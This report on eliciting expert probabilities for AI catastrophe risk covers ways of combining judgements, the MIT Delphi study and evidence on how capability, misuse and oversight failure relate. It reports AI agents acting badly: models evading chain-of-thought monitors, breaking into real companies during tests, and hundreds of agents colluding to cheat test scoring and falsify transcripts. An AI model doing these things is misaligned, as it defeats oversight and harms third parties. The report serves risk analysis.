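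Suppose an expert's best guess for an event's probability is 20%, and the expert is 80% confident that it lies between 10% and 35%. A Beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 13 fits almost exactly. Its peak is 3/15, or 20%, and about 80% of its area lies within the range. But its mean is 4/17, or 23.5%, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it. The mean is the right estimate of the event's probability, so using the peak would understate the risk.

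The IDEA protocol does not specify whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a peak. Murray and colleagues treat it as the peak. The office asked its experts for the mean, so it can use their answers directly.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The office's 30% for C is an ordinary average of the experts' probabilities. Some analysts average odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Analysts usually average them by multiplying the experts' odds together and taking the root that matches the number of experts, such as the tenth root for ten experts. For C this gives odds of about 0.35, or a probability of 26%.

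The gap is wider when experts disagree about something rare. The three experts in the earlier example put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.87%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.47%.

Experts' answers can be combined by averaging their probabilities or by taking the geometric mean of their odds, and there are mathematical arguments for both. If all the experts agree that a new report should double the odds of an event, doubling each expert's odds and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then doubling, which isn't true of averaging probabilities. But if each expert gives probabilities for all eight combinations of C, M and O, the averages of those probabilities still add up to 100%, while the probabilities implied by the mean odds generally don't. The two methods also react differently to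 extreme answers, since a single answer of 0% reduces the mean odds to zero, while a single answer of 99% can greatly raise the average probability.

The office averages probabilities because the probabilities of the eight combinations must sum to 1, and because it would rather give a worried minority too much influence than too little. Averaging each factor separately still loses information, since the experts most worried about one factor may also be the most worried about the other two.

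A similar choice arises with ranges. Hemming and colleagues average the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately, which is quick and easy to explain. But if one expert is sure that a probability is between 10% and 20%, and another is sure it is between 70% and 80%, the result is a range of 40% to 50%, which neither believes. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that large comparisons, using data from 73 studies, found that this method performs worse than averaging whole distributions. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by picking one expert at random in each run of their simulation and using only that person's estimates.

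### Weighting experts by their record

So far every expert has been given equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the scoring.

For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into the intervals in those proportions. To measure how far they depart from them, the analyst calculates

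D = 2n × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

where n is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

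With ten questions, an expert whose four intervals contain one, four, four and one of the true answers gets the highest possible score, 0.83. An expert with one, six, two and one scores 0.39. Hanea and Nane consider both well calibrated and warn against reading much into such differences, but a score below 0.05 suggests a real problem. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if all of them had been well calibrated.

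Calibration alone would reward vagueness. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they always contain the truth, with five true answers on each side of the middle value, still scores 0.55. The information score corrects for this by comparing the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over all plausible answers:

information = the sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p/r)

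Here r is the share of the plausible range that the interval covers. If plausible answers run from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 4, 24 and 64 scores 0.33, and one who gives 48, 60 and 72 scores 0.99. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, often 0.05, get no weight.

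The method works best for quantities. Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but analysts have seldom used it, and it needs many more seed questions. The office can turn O into a quantity by asking for the longest time that serious harmful use or behaviour will continue before anyone stops it. O is present if the answer is more than 48 hours.

Suppose three experts answer this question after ten seed questions. Expert 1 gives a middle value of 24 hours and an upper value of 64. The chance of exceeding 64 hours is 5%, and the chance of falling between 24 and 64 is 45%. The analyst spreads that 45% evenly, so 16/40 of it, or 18 percentage points, is above 48 hours. Adding the 5% above 64 hours gives this expert a probability of 23% for O. The other rows of the table use the same calculation, and all the figures are invented.

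| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight | Values given (hours) | Probability of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 67% | 4, 24, 64 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 33% | 2, 16, 56 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0% | 48, 60, 72 | 95% |

Equal weights would give 44%, but the performance weights give 20% because Expert 3, the most precise of the three, missed the true answer on half the seed questions.

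The office should trust the 20% only if a good record on the seed questions carries over to the real one. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, in the same format and preferably from the same field. They mention studies in which experts who did well at estimating single quantities tended to do worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other, which is a concern for any joint test. Unpublished reports on how long companies took to stop computer intrusions could supply seed questions for O, but there is almost nothing similar for attempts at mass harm.

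The evidence for performance weighting is reasonably good in fields where analysts can check the answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report a 43% improvement in predictions from performance-weighted combinations of experts' distributions, compared with 29% from equally weighted ones. Equal weights often do about as well when analysts need only a central estimate.

The office adopts the 20%. Its three marginal probabilities are therefore 30% for C, 10% for M and 20% for O.

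### The MIT Delphi study

The MIT study that supplied one of the earlier definitions of catastrophe is much larger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published in June, gives the full results. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of those experts, 214 completed every round.

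The experts rated 24 risks. Each expert rated only the risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

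The earlier count of 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is for business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Four of the most severe risks changed as follows.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
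| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

These are averages of probabilities, and the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe, so the averaging method matters. If half of a panel answered 1% and the other half 40%, the average would be 20.5%, close to the figure for dangerous capabilities. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead would give 7.6%. The number of risks above 10% could therefore depend on the method.

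The 24 figures can't be combined into a joint probability, because the experts did not estimate how the risks depend on each other. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the less likely catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the figure for the most likely. If all 24 were independent, it would be at least 89%, even if each of the 18 risks had only a 10% chance and each of the other six only 5%.

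The risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so two of the figures may partly cover the same event.

The figures for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure are each the probability that a risk causes a catastrophe. They can't replace the marginal probabilities of C, M and O, which are only the probabilities that each factor is present. A catastrophic attack already involves an attempt, a system good enough to help and, usually, a failure to stop it, so multiplying the three figures would count much of the same chain of events three times.

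### How accurate AI forecasters are

Nobody can check the MIT probabilities until the period they cover ends. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk because generalist forecasters lack the technical knowledge to compare 24 risks, but concede that forecasters might be better calibrated. They cite long-range forecasting research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events.

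They also report that their averages agree with estimates on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is a loose standard, since 20% and 2% would count as agreeing. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters. One threshold was 800 million deaths, compared with MIT's one million, so the difference in estimates doesn't show that either group is wrong.

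Experts seem to have erred in the other direction on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't contradict the research on extreme outcomes, because an expert can underestimate what AI systems will be able to do and still overestimate the harm that will follow. The finding gives the office reason to suspect that 30% is too low for C. It is less relevant to M and O, because benchmarks don't measure how many people want to cause mass harm or how well anyone is watching them.

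Murray and colleagues tested whether a cybersecurity expert would notice false probabilities. They gave him 12 to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than producing a good estimate.

### Language models as simulated experts

Asking experts for probabilities is slow. Murray and colleagues found that one risk model could take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and few people understand both. They therefore tried replacing the panel with a language model. They wrote profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, such as a tester who breaks into companies' systems with permission, had the model answer as each one, and averaged the five answers.

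The simulated experts' estimates were sensible in some respects. The estimated help to attackers rose with the AI system's capability, and changed in the expected direction when the attackers or defenders became stronger. The estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when Murray and colleagues described the same AI systems by their scores on one benchmark instead of another.

The comparison with people was less clear. The simulated experts' trends and reasons closely matched those of one of two human groups, but they were much more doubtful than the human experts that a system able to solve every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would be useful in real attacks. They may have been right, since hacking exercises differ from real attacks, but nobody can check without known outcomes. Consistent answers don't show that they were right, because a model can repeat the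 same error. Five profiles played by one language model share all of its training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. An office could reasonably use simulated experts to test its questions or find estimates that need more discussion, but it shouldn't count them as extra panel members.

### Whether agreement among experts is evidence

Many human experts on AI risk read the same papers, attend the same conferences and entered the field because they were already worried. If their errors are similar, adding more experts helps very little. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.3, averaging n experts reduces error only as much as averaging n/(1 + 0.3 × (n − 1)) independent experts would. Ten experts are then equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and 272 are equivalent to 3.3. The MIT study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities,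 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not the errors they all share.

Differences in who replies can also bias the average. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Suppose half of a field puts some risk at 30% and the other half puts it at 5%. If 30% of the more worried half reply but only 10% of the rest do, the response rate is again 20%, and the survey average is about 24%, although the average for the field is 17.5%. Inviting more people in the same way would not correct this bias.

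Experts may agree because their shared sources are right, as engineers agree about how much weight a bridge can carry. This is a good reply in fields where experience has repeatedly tested the sources, which it has not yet done for AI catastrophe. The results from Cooke's method are a better reply. Hanea and Nane found that combinations of experts were much better calibrated than most of the individuals in the same studies. If the experts had all made the same errors, combining their judgements would have achieved little. However, those experts were answering questions with known answers, and errors about unprecedented events may be more alike.

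Organisers can reduce the problem by recruiting from several fields, collecting estimates before any discussion, and including people with no professional stake in AI risk. These steps don't correct a mistaken belief that all the fields share. The office therefore doesn't treat its 30% average for C as more certain just because ten people contributed to it, and publishes the individual answers, from 5% to 70%, alongside the average.

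## Evidence on whether capability, misuse and oversight failure rise together

The hypothetical office has a probability for each factor but doesn't yet know how the factors depend on one another. Before asking its ten experts about this, it briefs them on the evidence, most of it from 2026. The experts have already finished estimating the separate factors, so the briefing can't anchor those estimates.

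Two factors can both become more likely over the years without being dependent. If everyone knew exactly how fast AI would improve, the experts would have allowed for it in their marginal probabilities, and learning that one factor had occurred might not change their estimate for another. Dependence can arise when the factors share a source of uncertainty. If nobody knows how fast AI will improve, and fast progress would make both a dangerous capability (C) and an oversight failure (O) more likely, the speed of progress links the two, as the theft of a model's weights did in the earlier example. The experts therefore need evidence that whatever makes one factor more likely also affects another.

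### Capability and oversight

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers use other models to check it for signs of trouble. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote there. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily hide a plan from someone reading it.

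Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company reported both a large gain in a dangerous capability and a loss of oversight in the same model. However, this is only one model, and the evidence of evasion comes mainly from tests in which people told it to evade.

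Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that models that were better at predicting text before any further training could also solve more problems without writing out their steps. Some design changes had the same effect. Later training that rewards good results could increase a model's control over what it wrote. This is the best evidence in the briefing for a common cause of capability (C) and oversight failure (O), because the same improvements can make a model more capable and its reasoning harder to follow.

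The study measured two stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, and Pachocki calls both imperfect. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some separate tests. Some independent support comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI says its tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

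Competition over cost could spread the problem between companies. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. If competitors copy the design, the same commercial pressure will have weakened oversight at several companies, but in September this was still a prediction.

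All this evidence concerns one part of oversight. Under the office's definition, O occurs only if safeguards, monitoring and human response all fail for 48 hours, and monitors can also check what a model does. The evidence gives experts reason to assign O a higher probability when C is present, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

### Capability and misuse attempts

Better tools might attract more attackers, which would link C with misuse attempts (M). Cyber findings from 2026 show that the tools have improved. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, lists 19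 instances of such actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of this shows that more people are trying to cause mass harm. The testers wanted to measure hacking ability, and the models exceeded their instructions, so these cases are closer to the scenario in which a capable system causes harm without a misuse attempt. A count of serious attempts before and after capable models became available would be evidence for a link between C and M, but nobody appears to have published one.

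Counts of AI incidents are poor evidence on whether capability, misuse and oversight failure rise together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's yearly count rose from 179 incidents in 2023 to 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's account of a report by the insurer Allianz. Allianz connects the rise with lawsuits over copyright, privacy, discrimination and false statements by AI systems, which have little to do with mass harm. The number of people using AI also grew over those years.

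The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory found no clear benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks either with language models or with the internet alone. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

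The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. These percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. If language models had doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a quarter of the time. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for individual tasks and estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, well before those in the cyber findings.

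The trial is more informative about C than about M. The office's test for C is whether a system can guide non-specialists through the hardest steps of an attack, and the trial measured something similar. M includes attempts with systems that are too weak to help, so it depends on both what potential attackers believe about AI and what AI can do. A heavily publicised release might prompt attempts even if the model turned out to be little help. Such a release is a plausible common cause, but the case for it rests on reasoning about motives. Experts have much less evidence for a link between C and M than for one between C and O.

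### Whether safeguards fail together

Developers rely on several safeguards because they don't fully trust any one of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in one case in ten, the same rate as a single safeguard.

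To find out which of these cases is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training AI systems so that they behave as intended. They asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, including any loss of performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capability jumps suddenly.
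- Models learn early in training to pretend to be well behaved.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but applies what it learned dangerously elsewhere.

The last column of the table below counts the conditions that they marked as a problem for each technique.

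| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions marked |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person chooses the winner | 5, with 1 unclear |
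| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six conditions marked, including all five marked for human feedback. A developer who combined the three would therefore still be exposed to those five conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one marked condition, dangerous behaviour outside training, so they would make a better pair if developers could combine them, though nobody has yet shown that they can. The three techniques that overlap most are also cheap and easy to add to current training methods,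 so pressure to save money tends to favour safeguards with the same weaknesses.

Dung and Mai marked a condition if it gave a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing. Two techniques could both be at risk under a condition without failing in the same cases, so these counts are not correlations. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and their table and text disagree in places. For example, in the table iterated amplification has no problem with deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, which is a large part of O. Their comparison is a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar safeguards, but it doesn't give the correct joint probability.

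*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured shared errors more directly, using the answers of more than 350 language models to test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but larger and more accurate models did so even when they came from different developers.

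Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Both findings are a problem for a developer that uses one model to check another. Similarity here means agreement beyond what independent errors would produce. For example, two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81.3% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is about 0.36, on a scale where zero means no more agreement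 than expected and one means complete agreement.

Both studies probably overstate the problem somewhat. If the answer key is wrong, for example, two good models that give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Answering test questions is also very different from watching an AI agent for signs of sabotage. More recent evidence on monitoring is limited. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), AISI warns that models of the same family may have similar blind spots when one monitors another.

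### One evaluator and several developers

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says all three involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that assesses models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

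Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, report that an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test. The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that someone had left the internet connection open by mistake.

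Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the publicly reported issue came from a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three. Irregular's account concentrates on one in which a fictional company happened to have the same name as a real one, which may explain some of the difference. Both companies say the models had internet access that the tests were not supposed to provide. An assessor should therefore treat the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google as results of one common cause, not as three independent failures.

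Not every incident in 2026 had this cause. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says Irregular was also involved in an incident that OpenAI disclosed. But in OpenAI's best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face, an agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown security flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in AISI's test.

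A shared supplier changes how many developers fail together. Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance of an oversight failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 27.1%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If all three depend entirely on the same supplier, both figures are 10%. The chance of any failure is then lower, but every failure affects all three developers at once. Experts who consider only whether O occurs may miss this effect on the size of the loss.

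The Anthropic incidents also show how one mistaken belief can weaken several safeguards. Anthropic says that checking all the routes to the internet, watching the tests as they ran or reviewing the records more thoroughly could have revealed the problem earlier. These checks would have seemed less urgent to people who believed the environment had no internet connection. The models had received the same false information and treated real companies as part of the exercise.

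### Hundreds of agents in one attack

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is a clearer example of AI agents failing together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

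Many of the agents had the same reason to cheat, because mistakes in the test had made their tasks impossible. Most of the activity came from one internal model. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. Once in contact, the agents could also recruit and help one another.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much communication between agents matters. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an attack on their own. The chance that at least one does is 86%. If the agents can't communicate, the expected number of attackers is two, and the chance of 700 is practically zero. If the first attacker can recruit several hundred others, the chance of a large joint attack rises to about 86%. Safety tests of each agent separately would find almost nothing wrong.

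The agents also interfered with the evidence overseers would use. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, though only on a small scale. The human response was also weak. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) questions why OpenAI did not add enough monitoring after learning that the agents had reached the internet.

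This is strong evidence that copies of one model can fail together, and that containment and human response can fail in the same incident. It is weaker evidence about C and O as the office defines them, because the main model was internal and unavailable to the public, nobody was attempting mass harm, and METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### Evidence that danger leads to stronger safeguards

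People may respond to a dangerous capability by improving oversight, which would make O less likely when C is present. For example, OpenAI says it required its strictest security for work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level, and that it paused many projects until they met the new standard. Astra also resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often.

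A model that is harder to monitor can therefore still cause less undetected harm. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors miss 10% of the cases, so ten go undetected. If a newer model misbehaves only 50 times, monitors would have to miss more than 20% of the cases for more than ten to go undetected. OpenAI has published evidence that both the frequency of misbehaviour and the share that monitors miss changed for Astra, but not enough to show whether undetected misbehaviour rose or fell. The comparison is also less reliable if monitors fail to flag some of Astra's misbehaviour because Astra hides it better.

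Incidents have led to quick responses too. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents' break-in. OpenAI designed that system after the attack, so the replay was an easy test. Better evidence comes from a new incident in September, when a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

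More capable models may also behave better. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Capable AI helps defenders and researchers as well as attackers. OpenAI uses models to review other models' reasoning and to test its own security. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they say the agents are often unreliable. Allianz found that companies with AI tools for preventing and detecting attacks had materially lower costs from security breaches, but these companies may also have had better security in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

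These responses protect only models that a developer controls, whereas C also covers models that anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Pardesi and Dey report that the US government planned to exempt downloadable models from its voluntary safety tests. Withholding one model may also bring only a short delay, since thezvi, in *AI #197*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest leading model a few months later. The office counts O as present if it happens at any time in the five years, so safeguards that a developer adds after the first failure can reduce later losses but can't remove that failure from the count.

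On balance, the evidence favours positive dependence between C and O, though strong responses may cancel much of it at the most careful developers. The dependence is probably strongest for models outside a developer's control.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

Anthropic's review seems to give experts a starting point for calculating the chance of an oversight failure from these incidents, because it reports both the number of bad runs and the total. Six of 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a similar figure, fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

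The estimated rate and its uncertainty depend on whether the assessor counts runs, incidents or causes. Anthropic had six bad runs, three incidents and arguably one cause. Six independent events give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 13.1 expected events, a sixfold range. One event gives an interval of about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. If one mistake caused all six bad runs, counting them as independent makes the rate look much more certain than it is.

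Even a precise rate from these tests would not apply to ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off safeguards that it says would have blocked the behaviour. Converting a rate per test run into a five-year probability would also require estimates of how many comparable runs will take place and how often their failures will coincide.

The list of known incidents is also incomplete. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Irregular told Google about the Gemini incidents in late July, but Google disclosed them only after a newspaper asked about them in September. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically.

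Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to measure dependence, because the assessor also needs to know how often nothing went wrong. Suppose a list contains eight oversight failures involving highly capable systems and 12 involving weaker ones, out of 1,000 systems in use. If 100 of the systems are highly capable, their failure rate is 8%, compared with 1.3% for the rest, which would be strong dependence. If 400 are highly capable, the rate is 2% for both groups, and there is no dependence.

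## Asking experts how the factors depend on one another

Incident records can't show how often the three factors occur together, so the office has to ask its ten experts. They have already estimated each factor separately and read the evidence on dependence. They now have to say how much their estimate of one factor would change if they learned about another.

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways to ask experts about dependence. It treats dependence as a property of an expert's beliefs, so two experts can reasonably disagree about it. For example, an expert who is already certain about the speed of AI progress has less reason to change their estimate for an oversight failure (O) after learning of a dangerous capability (C).

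### Ways to ask

For yes-or-no factors, the obvious approach is to ask for a conditional probability: "Suppose you learn that C was present at some time in the five years. What is the probability that a misuse attempt (M) also occurred?" The words "suppose you learn" matter because an expert who instead imagines a company releasing a dangerous model tomorrow will estimate only what the release would cause. Learning in 2031 that C was present would also suggest that AI had progressed quickly, which could have encouraged attempts in other ways. The joint probability has to include all of these links between C and M.

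Some tests use quantities instead, such as the number of attacks and the hours that pass before anyone stops them. The analyst can ask for the probability that one quantity is above the expert's own middle value, given that the other is. An answer of 50% means independence. To turn any other answer, p, into a correlation, the analyst has to assume a shape for the joint distribution. If the two quantities follow a joint bell curve,

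correlation = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

with the angle in radians, so an answer of 70% becomes about 0.59. Under another shape, the same answer could go with a very different chance that both quantities are extreme.

In a joint question, experts estimate the probability that both quantities are high, for example that both are in the top tenth of their ranges. If the quantities are independent, that probability is 1%, but few people find this obvious, and people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen.

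The analyst can also ask experts for the correlation itself, as a number from −1 to 1, or offer a verbal scale. One such scale runs from 1, a very strong negative relationship, to 7, a very strong positive one. The analyst converts each rating to a correlation by subtracting 4 and dividing by 3, so a 6 becomes 0.67.

Another method is to ask experts to compare two cases drawn at random. For example, if one student is taller than another, what is the probability that she is also heavier? The rank correlation is twice this probability minus one, so an answer of 75% gives a correlation of 0.5. The method works for students because there are many to draw from, but experts can't picture a population of five-year periods with advanced AI.

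### How well people answer

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, and the quantities included share prices and people's heights and weights. The table gives results for five of the methods. An inconsistent answer is one that no real pair of quantities could match.

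| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, asked directly | Best of the six | Not prone to inconsistent answers |
| Verbal scale | Good | Good |
| Comparing two random cases | Reasonable | Rarely inconsistent |
| Conditional probability | Fourth of the six | Among the worst |
| Joint probability | Worst of the six | Often inconsistent |

The participants also found it easier to estimate the correlation directly than to answer the alternative questions. This is surprising because a correlation is the most abstract of the quantities they were asked for, but the students had training and most people know roughly how height and weight are related.

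Other studies had different results. Werner and colleagues cite one in which researchers concluded that even trained statisticians would have difficulty estimating correlations, including when they could see the data plotted. In another, 14 experts judged how sulphur dioxide emissions were related to fine particles in the air in Alabama. The three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but estimates of conditional probabilities were more accurate on average. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had used two versions of the underlying model.

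The office uses conditional probabilities anyway, because its factors are rare yes-or-no events. With marginal probabilities of 30% for C and 10% for M, the correlation between them can't be higher than 0.51 or lower than −0.22. An expert who considers the link strong and answers 0.7 has given an impossible answer, and so has one who picks 6 on the verbal scale. Conditional probabilities can also determine how often all three factors occur together, which correlations between pairs can't, and an event tree can use them directly. Werner and colleagues reviewed 53 case studies of expert judgement about dependence and found the same preference for conditional probabilities.

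The office can reduce the errors that the experiments found. A common error is to confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. C is three times as common as M, so if M has a 20% chance of occurring when C is present, C has a 60% chance of being present when M occurs. An expert who hears "C and M" and thinks of typical attackers may answer 60% when asked for the probability of M given C. It may help to ask about counts, as in "Of 100 five-year periods in which C is present, in how many does M occur?" Studies of single probabilities found that this wording improved accuracy.

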